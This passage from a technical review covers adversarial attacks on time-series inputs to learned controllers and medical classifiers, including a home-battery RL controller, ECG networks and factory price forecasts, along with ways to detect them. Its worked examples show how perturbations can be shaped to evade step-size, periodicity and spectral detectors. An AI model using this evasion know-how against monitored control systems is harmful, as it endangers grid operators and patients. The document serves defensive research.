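Broda-Milian and colleagues tested whether a year of falsified observations was plausible as a whole, and explicitly left aside which observations were false. They also gave the test an advantage by comparing the falsified readings with the true readings for the same hours. A defender has only historical data, and new data can differ from it for harmless reasons. The researchers cite the spread of electric vehicles and shifts in local weather. Zhou and colleagues also note that MMD tests in general detect a difference between two sets of data, whether or not an attacker caused it.

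A rough calculation with the thesis's figures suggests how much data a defender might need. Clean temperature steps averaged about 0.7 °C, and the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.75 °C. The attack added 0.34 °C to the average step. For that increase to reach three standard errors, the number of hours has to be

n = (3 × 0.75 / 0.34)² ≈ 44.

This gives about an even chance of detection after two days, if the hours are independent and the defender knows the normal average exactly. Steps vary with the time of day and the weather, so a real monitor would need longer. Using several features at once could speed up detection.

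Zhou and colleagues measured how quickly MMD loses power with smaller samples. In their tests, it detected 91% of attacks with batches of 100 falsified images, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. These exact figures won't carry over to a battery controller, but at one observation an hour, a batch of 100 takes more than four days to collect. Mixing in clean readings makes detection harder still, and six falsified evening hours would be less than 4% of a week's data.

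An attacker may need less than a week. Broda-Milian and colleagues were concerned about load-altering attacks, in which someone manipulates electricity demand to destabilise the grid, and they note that a few false observations might be enough to cause a harmful spike. They couldn't determine how many because CityLearn doesn't simulate the wider grid. A test on a large set of readings might detect such an attack only after the damage was done.

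### Making the controller harder to mislead

Because detection may come late, the harm an undetected attack can do also matters. The researchers ran the constrained attack on three controllers. Two used a learning method called PPO. One of these chose from 20 fixed actions, and the other had continuous actions, so it could choose any level. The third controller used SAC, a method that works only with continuous actions. The table shows how much the attack increased each score, again relative to a home without a battery.

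| Measure | PPO, 20 fixed actions | PPO, continuous actions | SAC, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peaks | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Hour-to-hour swings in demand | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

The attack increased electricity consumption about a quarter as much when the controller chose from a fixed set of actions as when the same learning method used continuous actions. This is probably because any change in the input can shift a continuous output a little, whereas a controller with fixed actions keeps its choice until another action scores higher. In a test with a larger perturbation budget (ε = 0.05), the attack reversed the decision to charge or discharge in 95.7% of hours for SAC and 26.1% for PPO with fixed actions.

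Fixed actions did not help with swings in demand, which increased more than they did for SAC. The comparison between the two PPO controllers is also imperfect, because the continuous one needed 80 times as much training and a different reward to reach similar electricity consumption. Still, fixed actions did not clearly hurt performance in this task, and *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) reports that they can match continuous ones in other control problems.

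Fixed actions make attacks easier to detect because they force the attacker to make larger changes to the readings. Broda-Milian and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew only the controller's past observations and actions. To wipe out the saving in electricity, this attacker needed an ε of about 0.06 against SAC and 0.13 against PPO with fixed actions. The researchers found attacks above 0.03 statistically detectable in CityLearn, and the attack on PPO was much further above that threshold.

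In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025), controllers trained with coarsely rounded numbers matched or outperformed full-precision controllers at higher levels of random input noise. But random noise is a weak substitute for an attack. In the CityLearn study, random noise had to be almost ten times as large as a calculated perturbation to change the controller's actions equally often, and it had no significant effect on performance at any size tested, up to ε = 0.2.

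The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which the controller learns while an opponent falsifies its observations. In their version, ATLA, the controller and the opponent take turns learning. This controller lost less performance under every attack they tried. It relied more on the clock, which the opponent could not alter, and less on the battery's charge and the household's demand. But it used more electricity when there was no attack, and this increase outweighed the electricity it saved under attacks that used the controller's parameters. The researchers therefore don't recommend ATLA as a general defence against these attacks in CityLearn, though they think it could be worthwhile for a hydroelectric or large energy storage facility whose electricity consumption could significantly affect the grid.

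The training was also hard to get right. When the opponent's budget was too large, the controller learned never to use the battery, so it could not be misled but was also useless. With SAC, learning collapsed. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that, in general, the opponent in this kind of training learns to attack a fixed version of the controller even though the controller keeps changing.

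### Follow-up since 2024

No one appears to have published a replication of the detection result as of December 2026, so the evidence comes from one house, one year of data and one family of attacks. The experiment used CityLearn 2.0.0, and a newer version could support a stricter replication. *CityLearn v3* (2026) describes a simulator that distinguishes the action a controller requests from the one the equipment carries out, and enforces the equipment's power limits. A monitor could use that distinction and those limits to check whether a reported change in the battery's charge was physically possible.

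Broda-Milian proposed that future attacks on time series take the previous observation into account when limiting the current perturbation. Sun and colleagues have since produced false observations that are consistent with the controller's earlier observations, and these defeated the existing defences they tested. Their results don't show whether a test on hourly steps in a home battery system would detect such an attack, but future attacks may not produce the larger steps that made the 2024 attack detectable.

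## Checking daily cycles, heartbeats and other periodic patterns

A periodicity check looks for readings that don't fit their point in a cycle, such as a normal temperature reported at the wrong time of day. An attacker can produce this error even if every change from one reading to the next is small. The cycle may be a day, a week, a heartbeat or one turn of a motor, and a mismatch is stronger evidence when the feature follows its cycle more strictly.

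### Cycles that allow no exceptions

Clock and calendar features advance by rule. If h(t) is the hour of the day in hourly data, then

h(t+1) = [h(t) + 1] mod 24,

and the day of the week changes only at midnight. Many controllers receive the hour as a point on a circle, with the coordinates sin(2πh/24) and cos(2πh/24). The squares of the coordinates must add up to 1, and the point must move by exactly 15° an hour. A single violation proves that the data are wrong, once the defender has ruled out a missing reading or a change to summer time. A careful attacker will therefore leave the clock alone, as in the battery experiment.

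Sunlight is almost as strict. The sun's elevation a depends on the latitude φ, the sun's declination δ (which follows from the date) and the hour angle H, which is 15° for every hour from solar noon:

sin a = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H.

When the sun is well below the horizon, measured solar irradiance must be zero, apart from a few W/m² of sensor error. The battery experiment let the attacker change the irradiance reading by up to 3% of its range at any hour, including midnight. If full sun is 1,000 W/m², that is a change of up to 30 W/m². One reading of 30 W/m² at night is enough for an alarm, although the same change would be unremarkable at noon.

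### Four tests for approximate cycles

Outdoor temperature and household demand follow a daily cycle only roughly, because the weather varies and people don't keep exact hours. Let P be the number of readings in a cycle. For hourly data, P is 24 for a daily cycle and 168 for a weekly one.

The simplest test uses a separate baseline for each phase, or position in the cycle. To judge an 11:00 reading in May, for example, the defender needs the mean and standard deviation of clean 11:00 readings from earlier Mays. A reading at phase k = t mod P then has the score

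z(t) = [x(t) − mean(k)] / sd(k),

and the monitor might raise an alarm when the score is above 3 or below −3.

The seasonal difference,

x(t) − x(t−P),

compares a reading with the one from a full cycle earlier, so it doesn't need years of data. Suppose that temperature is a fixed daily cycle plus weather, and that the weather has variance w² and a correlation of ρ_P between one day and the next. The fixed cycle cancels, which leaves a variance of 2w²(1 − ρ_P). The phase baseline leaves a variance of w². The seasonal difference is therefore less noisy only if ρ_P is above 0.5, meaning that today's weather closely resembles yesterday's. It also relies on yesterday's reading being true.

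Autocorrelation at lag P measures how well a feature repeats over several cycles:

r(P) = Σ[x(t) − x̄][x(t−P) − x̄] / Σ[x(t) − x̄]²,

where x̄ is the average reading. A strong, regular cycle gives a value close to 1. Small perturbations hardly affect it. If they are random, with variance s², they multiply r(P) by σ²/(σ² + s²), where σ² is the variance of the clean signal. For the random 1.2 °C perturbations that tripled the variance of the hourly steps in the earlier example, this factor is 0.96, so the autocorrelation might fall only from 0.80 to 0.77.

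The last group of tests looks at the pattern of the whole series. The Fourier transform,

X(f) = Σ x(t)e^(−2πift),

expresses the series as a sum of waves of different frequencies f. The magnitude of X(f) gives the strength of each wave, and its angle gives the time at which the wave peaks. Hourly temperatures have a strong wave at f = 1/24, and a perturbation that keeps changing sign adds strength at high frequencies. A recurrence plot is a grid that compares every reading with every other reading:

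R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|.

A periodic signal produces diagonal stripes in this grid, P cells apart.

### A temperature peak four hours late

In another invented example, the true temperature on a clear May day follows a smooth wave between 8 and 20 °C that peaks at 15:00:

x(t) = 14 + 6 cos[2π(t − 15)/24].

The attacker can again shift readings by up to 6 °C, and uses this to delay the whole wave by four hours. The attack starts at 05:00, when the true and false waves cross, so the readings don't jump at the start.

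| Hour | True value (°C) | Perturbation | Reported value (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:00 | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 07:00 | 11.0 | −3.0 | 8.0 |
| 09:00 | 14.0 | −5.2 | 8.8 |
| 11:00 | 17.0 | −6.0 | 11.0 |
| 13:00 | 19.2 | −5.2 | 14.0 |
| 15:00 | 20.0 | −3.0 | 17.0 |
| 17:00 | 19.2 | 0 | 19.2 |
| 19:00 | 17.0 | +3.0 | 20.0 |
| 21:00 | 14.0 | +5.2 | 19.2 |
| 23:00 | 11.0 | +6.0 | 17.0 |
| 01:00 | 8.8 | +5.2 | 14.0 |
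| 03:00 | 8.0 | +3.0 | 11.0 |
| 05:00 | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |

The largest change in an hour is about 1.6 °C in both the true and the reported series, so a step-size limit of 4 °C, or even 2 °C, detects nothing.

The phase baseline may miss the attack too. If clean May readings at a given hour have a standard deviation of 3 °C and this day is otherwise average, the scores range only from −2 at 11:00 to +2 at 23:00. May days vary too much in overall warmth for a single hour to stand out, but the shape of the daily curve is more regular, so it helps to compare all 24 readings with the average day. In this idealised case, the correlation is 1 for the true readings and only 0.5 for the reported ones. The defender can also fit a wave to the day's readings and check when it peaks. If 99% of clear May days peak between 13:00 and 17:00, a peak at 19:00 should raise an alarm.

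Both of these tests need most of the day's readings. Requiring the temperature to rise by a minimum amount in the morning detects the attack sooner, because the reported temperature is the same at 09:00 as at 05:00, while the true temperature has risen by more than 5 °C. A warm front can also delay the peak, so the monitor should check other features, such as sunlight and pressure, before treating the day's readings as an attack.

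When the true readings repeat exactly each day, the seasonal differences on the first day of an attack equal the perturbations. If the attacker repeats the same perturbations the next day, the differences return to zero. If the attacker stops instead, the differences equal the perturbations with their signs reversed, even though every reading that day is true.

Autocorrelation can't detect a delay that is the same for every day in the window, because the delayed days resemble each other as closely as the true ones did. In the Fourier transform, a four-hour delay shifts the phase of the daily wave by 60° but doesn't change the strength of any frequency, so a detector that uses only the strengths will miss the attack. The recurrence plot contains the same values, moved four places along each axis. Finding the delay requires a test tied to clock time and a clock that the attacker can't change.

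### Recurrence-plot and frequency detectors

Most published detectors of this kind check for the small irregularities that gradient-based attacks add to a series, rather than for a peak at the wrong time. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, found that these irregularities appear as small marks in a recurrence plot. Their detector makes two altered copies of the plot, one with an image operation that suppresses small marks and one with an operation that amplifies them. Neither operation should change a clean plot much. The detector then computes two numbers from each of the three plots and passes all six to a model trained on clean data to recognize their normal range.

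They tested the detector on all 85 datasets in a public archive of time series, against the fast gradient sign method and three stronger variants. It ranked above random guessing and an older method from *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020). The older method looks for unusual values in measures of complexity and chaos. It reached 97% accuracy in its best case but failed to produce usable measurements on 13 of the 85 datasets.

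The 2023 paper ranks the detectors but does not report their detection rates, so its results are hard to apply in practice. The researchers also set the model to treat about a tenth of its clean training data as outliers, which suggests a high false-alarm rate. The attacker in the tests did not know about the detector.

In plots for two of the datasets, series with random noise looked clearly different from attacked series, which might help distinguish a noisy sensor from an attack. Computing time limits how much data the detector can examine at once, because the number of cells in the plot grows with the square of the series length. A week of hourly readings needs about 28,000 cells, and a year needs about 77 million. The detector was 3.65 times as fast as the older method on average, but slower on the longest series, which had 2,709 readings.

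*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) combines a Fourier detector with a wavelet detector. A wavelet transform measures the strength of each frequency around each moment, so it can find a brief disturbance that the Fourier transform spreads over the whole series. Each detector learns from clean data and flags series that deviate too much from it. The system calculates the share of series that each detector flags and uses the higher of the two. It labels a dataset clean if that share is below 13% and fully attacked if it is above 87%.

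The combination correctly identified 40 of 42 fully attacked datasets, made by applying seven attacks to six datasets of movement recordings. But the Fourier detector failed on one of the six, BasicMotions, where it flagged all of the clean series and, for five of the seven attacks, none of the attacked series. The wavelet detector made no false alarms on that dataset and flagged at least 97.5% of the attacked series for every attack. The system still labelled the clean data as attacked because it uses the higher of the two detectors' flagged shares. The paper doesn't explain the Fourier detector's failure. BasicMotions had only 40 training series, but another dataset with 30 caused no such problem.

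On the other five clean datasets, the higher of the two false-alarm rates ranged from about 4% to 12%. That was low enough for the system to label each dataset correctly, but a monitor that checked one series a day at a 12% rate would raise about 45 false alarms a year.

Smaller perturbations were much harder to detect. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the Fourier detector caught 82–84% of four gradient-based attacks on average, and the wavelet detector caught 90–93%. At 0.01, the rates fell to 54–58% for the Fourier detector and 43–45% for the wavelet detector. A defender should test such a detector on clean data from the installation where it will be used, and on perturbations with the smallest budget that could do harm.

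### When an irregular rhythm is the diagnosis

Periodicity checks are hardest to use on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Each heartbeat produces a sharp R peak, and the time between consecutive peaks, the R–R interval, is the length of the cycle. This interval changes with exercise and disease. Many recordings are also made without a doctor watching. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* that millions of smart watches and wristbands include a simple ECG.

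Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a neural network that classifies short heart recordings as normal, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise. A standard gradient-based attack left the recordings with square waves, which a real heart would not produce. When two specialists compared 100 altered recordings with the originals, they picked out the altered ones 95% of the time on average.

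The researchers then made each point of the perturbation a weighted average of its neighbours, and optimised the attack with this smoothing. The smooth attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. The specialists now identified the altered recording only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A small, smooth perturbation need not move the R peaks, so a test of the R–R intervals would probably not detect it. Han and colleagues suggest that people are less easily misled because they use coarser features, such as this interval. A monitor could use the same feature to check the network's diagnosis. For example, R–R intervals of 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.80 seconds have a standard deviation of 1.4% of their mean, while for intervals of 0.62, 0.95, 0.71, 1.10 and 0.78 seconds the figure is 23%. Atrial fibrillation usually makes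 the heartbeat irregular, so someone should look at the recording if the network reports it for the even series or reports a normal rhythm for the uneven one.

Irregular heartbeat intervals alone should not count as evidence of tampering. A monitor that discarded every irregular recording would hide atrial fibrillation, and Han and colleagues warn that missing this condition can increase the risk of stroke and heart failure. The monitor should still show the diagnosis, with the periodicity alarm beside it.

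Exercise causes a similar problem, because it changes both the rhythm and the shape of the heartbeat. In *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025) trained their models on ECGs from 54 people doing seven activities, from sitting to running. They replaced parts of one person's ECG with another's, recorded during the same activity, and smoothed the joins. Their best models used wavelets and detected the tampering with an average accuracy of about 98%. But the models had trained on the same kinds of replacement, so they might do worse against a different attack.

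### Checking the ECG against blood pressure or pulse

A second signal can help distinguish an irregular heartbeat from a false recording. Soon after the R peak, the heart contracts and blood pressure in the arteries rises. The optical pulse sensor in a watch detects the same beat as a change in blood volume. If the heart is really beating irregularly, the blood pressure and pulse signals should be irregular too.

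Blood pressure can help even when the ECG is merely noisy. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *ECG R-wave peaks marking with simultaneously recorded continuous blood pressure*, used it to locate heartbeats and scored about 97% on two databases. Blood pressure could also expose false heartbeats in an ECG. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, injected perturbations into a working ECG sensor and found that large perturbations could make the software count extra heartbeats. When they limited the size to avoid this, the attack worked in only 3 to 5 of 40 attempts.

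Cai and Venkatasubramanian (2018), in *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems*, built a detector that compares the ECG with arterial blood pressure in three-second windows. It works as follows:

1. It rescales both signals to run from 0 to 1 and plots them against each other, which gives a looping curve.
2. It lays a 50 × 50 grid over the curve and marks every cell that the curve enters.
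3. It tries to reconstruct this image from patterns learned from the person's own matched signals, and again from patterns learned from mismatched ones.
4. It raises an alarm if the mismatched patterns give the better reconstruction.

The detector needed ten minutes of training data for each of 33 people. It caught 99.5% of windows in which the ECG came from another person in this group and 98.9% of those in which the ECG came from someone outside the group. It also caught 98.2% of synthetic ECGs that imitated the victim's own heart rate and waveform. In validation tests, it was slightly less accurate for people with arrhythmias.

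On clean recordings, 3.78% of windows raised an alarm. With 1,200 windows an hour, that is about 45 false alarms an hour, far more than the few that Cai and Venkatasubramanian argue are better than a missed attack. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) estimates that a wearable heart monitor with a 4.7% false-positive rate would raise about 4,700 false alarms a day, and that requiring five consecutive abnormal beats would cut them by about 90%. If errors were independent, the cut would be much larger, so the estimate implies that they come in runs, for instance while the wearer is moving.

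These tests replaced whole windows of the ECG, a much larger change than the smooth attack by Han and colleagues makes. Each grid cell covers 2% of the signal's range, so a smaller perturbation might hardly alter the image.

Hospitals already compare signals to reduce false alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* reports that reviewers judged 88.8% of 12,671 arrhythmia alarms in intensive care to be false. In *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, an algorithm by Aboukhalil and colleagues used blood pressure to suppress 59.7% of false arrhythmia alarms. It suppressed no true alarms for most arrhythmias, but it suppressed 9.4% of true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. The first study included 502 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, and at that rate the algorithm would have silenced about 47 of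 them.

Two signals that nobody has tampered with can also conflict. *A Fast Multimodal Ectopic Beat Detection Method Applied for Blood Pressure Estimation* shows that a premature heartbeat can reduce the pulse wave to a small notch, so a real beat in the ECG may seem to have no pulse. In *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment*, a wrist sensor gave three false alerts, lasting from about one to more than two minutes, and its pulse signal was weak in two of them.

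The comparison also fails if the attacker controls the second signal. Cai and Venkatasubramanian assumed that the blood pressure readings were trustworthy, which they call a strong assumption. Securing the second sensor's data may not be enough. In *Physical Noninvasive Attacks on Photoplethysmogram by Computer Controlled Blood Pressure Cuff* (2023), Yoshida, Sawano and colleagues made beats disappear from a pulse sensor's readings by inflating a cuff around the wearer's upper arm.

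### Changes in the cycle and attacks that preserve it

Many changes in a cycle have harmless causes. On a public holiday, household demand may look like a Sunday's, so the baseline should account for holidays as well as the day of the week. When the clocks change for summer time, people's habits shift with them, but daily weather patterns still follow the sun. The defender should therefore compare demand by local time and weather by a clock that ignores summer time, such as UTC.

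Habits can also change permanently. A new job or an electric car can move a home's peak demand by several hours, and the old baseline will then trigger an alarm every day. As with step-size limits, someone should confirm the reason for the change before updating the baseline.

A variable-speed machine's cycle length changes with its speed. A motor shaft turns 25 times a second at 1,500 revolutions per minute and 20 times a second at 1,200, so a vibration test designed for 25 cycles a second would raise a false alarm whenever the motor slowed down. Engineers can solve this by comparing vibration at equal angles of the shaft instead of equal times, but they need a speed sensor that the attacker can't falsify.

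Attackers can also design perturbations that keep the cycle intact. The attack in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) edits the frequencies of a series so that the changes fit its trends and periodic patterns. *SCAR* (2025) uses perturbations that imitate biologically plausible ECG shapes instead of adding jitter. An attacker who can build a copy of the detector can also optimise against it. Sokerin and colleagues trained a detector, then optimised their perturbations to mislead both it and the classifier.

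Some evasions need no optimisation, such as adding 2 °C to every temperature reading. This leaves the autocorrelation and the daily wave unchanged, and the seasonal difference shows the offset only on the first day of the attack. The phase baseline still shows it after that, but if readings at a given hour normally have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the offset changes each score by only 0.67.

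## Checking forecasts inside the data against later forecasts and readings

Adding 2 °C to every temperature reading preserves the daily cycle but makes the readings inconsistent with any weather forecast the attacker hasn't altered. Many controllers already receive weather forecasts as inputs. Of the battery controller's 31 features, 20 are the current values of five quantities and their forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. A monitor that stores these forecasts can compare them with each other and with later readings, without needing its own predictor.

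### Four values for the same hour

The controller receives four values for the temperature at 15:00 on Wednesday. Suppose the forecasts are perfect, the true temperature is 20 °C, and the attacker adds or subtracts 1.2 °C independently each time.

| Time received | Type of value | Perturbation (°C) | Reported value (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 15:00 | 24-hour forecast | +1.2 | 21.2 |
| Wednesday 03:00 | 12-hour forecast | −1.2 | 18.8 |
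| Wednesday 09:00 | 6-hour forecast | +1.2 | 21.2 |
| Wednesday 15:00 | Reading | −1.2 | 18.8 |

No value is more than 1.2 °C from the truth, but the highest and lowest differ by 2.4 °C. If plus and minus are equally likely, all four perturbations have the same sign in one hour out of eight, and the other seven hours contain a mismatch of 2.4 °C.

The monitor has to match values by the hour they describe, not the hour they arrive. If fₖ(t) is the forecast received at time t for k hours later, the four values to compare are f₂₄(t−24), f₁₂(t−12), f₆(t−6) and the reading x(t). A one-hour matching error, for instance when the clocks change, would cause repeated false alarms.

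### When the forecasts are copies of later data

Some simulators produce a "forecast" by looking up the later value in the same file. In that case,

f₂₄(t−24) = f₁₂(t−12) = f₆(t−6) = x(t),

and any difference larger than a rounding error proves that the data have changed.

In the version of CityLearn made for its 2022 competition, which Broda-Milian and colleagues used, the weather forecasts exactly match the later values. A competitor, ludwigbald, asked in the forum thread *Weather Data "Predictions"* whether this was intentional. An organiser confirmed that it was, and added that earlier competitions had used the true values with some noise. The organiser's reply doesn't cover electricity prices, and CityLearn's documentation lists the names and units of the forecasts without explaining how they are made. A defender can check whether the price forecasts are also copies by subtracting them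 from the later prices in a clean year and seeing whether every difference is zero.

The detection tests in the battery experiment used step sizes and whole sets of observations, so they give no detection rate for this check. But the attack calculated the perturbations for each observation separately, so the falsified forecasts would almost certainly have contradicted later values as soon as the two could be compared, six hours into the year. That result would be weak evidence about a real house, where forecasts are not copies of the actual future values.

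CityLearn is poorly suited to testing some other comparisons. *The CityLearn Challenge 2022* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the building data come from real homes, while the weather data describe a typical year at a nearby station. Another competitor complained in the forum thread that sunlight hardly matched solar output, so a check that compared the two would raise false alarms on clean data.

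### When the forecasts contain real errors

Real forecasts change as the target hour approaches. The monitor can compare each change, or revision, with past revisions between the same lead times:

- f₁₂(t−12) − f₂₄(t−24)
- f₆(t−6) − f₁₂(t−12)
- x(t) − f₆(t−6)

If a forecast is good, later forecasts and readings for the same hour should match it on average. A 24-hour forecast should already reflect everything the forecasters know. If they expected their next forecast for the same hour to be 1 °C higher, they would raise the current one by 1 °C. Forecasts may be consistently too warm or too cold for a particular site, so the defender should first subtract the average difference found in clean data.

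Suppose the revision from the 6-hour forecast to the reading has a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, and the alarm limit is three standard deviations, or 1.8 °C. If the revisions follow a bell curve, an attack that adds a constant 2 °C to the readings alone would exceed the limit in 63% of hours, although it would hardly affect the phase-baseline score. A badly calibrated thermometer would have the same effect.

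Opposite perturbations of 1.2 °C on the 6-hour forecast and the reading would push their difference past the limit 84% of the time. Longer lead times make detection harder. If the revision from the 24-hour to the 12-hour forecast has a standard deviation of 1 °C, the limit is 3 °C, and opposite perturbations of the same size would push the revision past it only 27% of the time. With three revisions an hour, clean data would also cause about 71 false alarms a year for temperature alone. Many would come in clusters, because a cold front that arrives late makes the forecasts wrong for several hours in a row.

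The noisy forecasts in older versions of CityLearn fall between these cases. *CityLearn* (2020) lists its temperature forecasts as accurate to ±0.3 °C at 6 hours, ±0.65 °C at 12 hours and ±1.35 °C at 24 hours. If those are hard limits, opposite perturbations of 1.2 °C have the following effect.

| Values compared | Largest clean difference (°C) | Smallest difference under attack (°C) |
|---|---|---|
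| 24-hour and 12-hour forecasts | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 12-hour and 6-hour forecasts | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| 6-hour forecast and reading | 0.30 | 2.10 |

The attack can escape notice in the first comparison but not in the other two.

A dataset can also need its forecasts checked against both later forecasts and readings. *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (2024) uses Sinergym, a building simulator that randomly modifies a standard weather profile to create each year's weather. The forecasts for 1, 3 and 6 hours ahead come from the unmodified profile, so they differ from the readings. But the three forecasts for the same hour should be identical, and a mismatch between them would prove that the data had been changed.

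### What consistency costs the attacker

To pass the exact check, the attacker has to apply the same perturbation to all four values for a given target hour. Adding 1.2 °C to the 24-hour forecast on Tuesday afternoon means adding 1.2 °C to the 12-hour forecast that night, the 6-hour forecast on Wednesday morning and the reading on Wednesday afternoon. An attacker who wants a false reading on Wednesday therefore has to start on Tuesday. Stopping also takes a day, because the attacker has to keep matching the last false 24-hour forecast through its target hour.

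At each hour, the attacker can freely choose only the perturbation to the 24-hour forecast, because earlier choices have already fixed the other three perturbations. If CityLearn's price forecasts are also copies, the attacker's free choices among the forecasted features and their readings fall from 20 an hour to 5.

The four values also affect four different decisions, and the most harmful perturbation may be positive for one and negative for another. Let g₁ to g₄ be the gradients of the controller's loss with respect to the four values. For small perturbations, an attacker who can choose each one separately raises the total loss by about

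ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃| + |g₄|),

while one who has to use the same perturbation four times raises it by

ε|g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄|.

If the gradients are equal in size and their signs are random, the first expression is always 4 units and the second averages 1.5, so requiring consistency removes about 62% of the effect. If all the signs agree, it removes none of the effect. The attacker also has to commit to a perturbation a day before the reading arrives, without knowing how full the battery will be or how much electricity the household will use.

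These requirements are looser in practice because real forecasts have errors, so the perturbation can change between forecasts as long as the revisions look normal. An attacker who can access only the thermometer can't alter the forecasts to match, which is a good reason to get the forecasts over a separate, authenticated connection.

### How long the defender has to wait

When the forecasts are exact copies of the later readings, a false reading can raise an alarm immediately because the monitor has already stored three forecasts for that hour. A false 6-hour or 12-hour forecast can also raise an alarm immediately because the monitor has stored at least one earlier forecast for the same hour. A false 24-hour forecast cannot be checked until the 12-hour forecast arrives, and by then the controller has made 12 hourly decisions using false forecasts. If the forecasts contain real errors, the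 12-hour forecast may not show whether the 24-hour forecast was false, and the defender may have to wait the full 24 hours for the reading.

The defender can shorten the wait by storing more forecasts than the controller uses. If the weather service updates its forecast every hour and covers every hour of the next day, the monitor can compare a 24-hour forecast with the 23-hour forecast for the same time, issued one hour later. Fetching a second copy over another connection would allow an immediate comparison but wouldn't help if the attacker had altered the forecast at its source.

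### One timestamp, one value

Forecasting models often take a window of recent readings as input, and each new window overlaps the last. Suppose window n contains the L readings from v(n) to v(n+L−1). The next window drops the oldest reading and adds a new one, so every other value must be the same:

entry l+1 of window n = entry l of window n+1, for l from 1 to L−1.

With a window of 96 readings, the monitor already has 95 of the values in each new window. If one has changed, either someone has altered the data or the provider has issued a correction, which the provider should log. The check is useful when a complete window arrives over the network each time. If the defender's own software builds the windows from stored readings, each reading arrives only once, so the attacker cannot send conflicting versions.

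Most published attacks on forecasting models would fail this check. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that these attacks calculate perturbations separately for each window, so the same timestamp gets several different values. Their attack allows only one perturbation per timestamp. It adds up the gradients from every window that contains the timestamp, adjusts the perturbation in the direction that increases the total error, and repeats this ten times. No value may change by more than 10%.

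The consistency requirement greatly weakened the attacks. On road-traffic data with the TimesNet model, seven of eight older attacks raised the mean squared error by 60–105% when they could use conflicting values. The new attack raised it by 15.5%. When Su and colleagues made the older attacks consistent by randomly picking one of the conflicting perturbations for each timestamp, none raised the error by more than 3.8%.

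The gradient calculation above gives a similar result. For 96 unrelated gradients of equal size, a shared perturbation would keep only about 8% of the effect of separate perturbations. The new attack kept more, 15–26% of the effect of the seven older attacks, perhaps because neighbouring windows are so similar that their gradients often agree.

A consistent attack still raised the error, averaged over four models, by 9.5% on the traffic data, 10.9% on data from electricity transformers and 25.7% on electricity consumption. When Su and colleagues calculated the perturbations on one model and used them against another, the average increases were only 2–8%. A live attacker might not achieve even the larger increases, because the calculation uses readings that come after the one being falsified.

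In their plots, the consistent perturbations were also smoother than those from older attacks, so a step-size limit would be less likely to detect them. The researchers leave a defence against such attacks to future work.

### Falsified forecasts in factory scheduling

An attack on forecasts can be costly even if all the factory's sensors are accurate. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) studied factories that save money by using more electricity when it is cheap. A neural network predicted the next day's hourly prices in Germany from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of electricity demand, wind power and solar power. The attacker falsified these inputs, and the factory planned its production from the resulting forecast.

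One attack was designed to make the price forecast as wrong as possible. The other, the mirror attack, was designed to flip the daily price curve around its average so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the mirror attack cost the factories more.

A forecast with smaller errors can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the true prices in two hours are €50 and €100 per MWh. A forecast of €100 and €150 is wrong by €50 in both hours, but the factory still correctly buys in the first hour. A forecast of €80 and €70 is wrong by only €30 in both hours, but it leads the factory to buy in the second hour, when the true price is higher.

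Kortmann and Cramer judged by eye that perturbations of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation could go unnoticed. With perturbations of that size, four simulated electrolysis plants kept more than 90% of their savings in November 2024. A hydrogen plant that would have saved €896,000 that month paid an extra €40,900 under the mirror attack. When the perturbations were five times as large, the hydrogen plant paid an extra €785,500, and an aluminium plant paid more than it would have by running at a constant rate.

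The researchers removed some obvious signs of tampering, such as solar power at night, but did not test a detector. They suggest automated anomaly detection as future work. A detector could compare the falsified forecasts with later measurements of demand, wind and solar power, although perturbations of a tenth of a standard deviation might be smaller than the normal forecast errors.

The defender could also compare the price forecast with the actual prices once the market publishes them. The mirror attack does harm by changing which hours look cheap, so this comparison should include how the hours rank by price as well as the average error. In the two-hour example, the harmful forecast would look better if the defender checked only the average error.

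## Predicting the next observation and measuring the error

Comparing forecasts works only if the data contain forecasts and the attacker hasn't altered them all to match. The defender can also build a predictor, use it to estimate each observation from earlier ones, and measure the error.

### From a prediction to an alarm

The predictor can be a formula or a trained model. It takes past observations and the system's last action, a(t), and produces an estimate x̂(t+1) of the next observation. The residual is

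e(t+1) = x(t+1) − x̂(t+1).

The defender fits the predictor to clean data, runs it on separate clean data, and sets the alarm limit at a high quantile of the residual sizes. Predictors usually fit their training data better than new data, so a limit taken from the training data would be too low.

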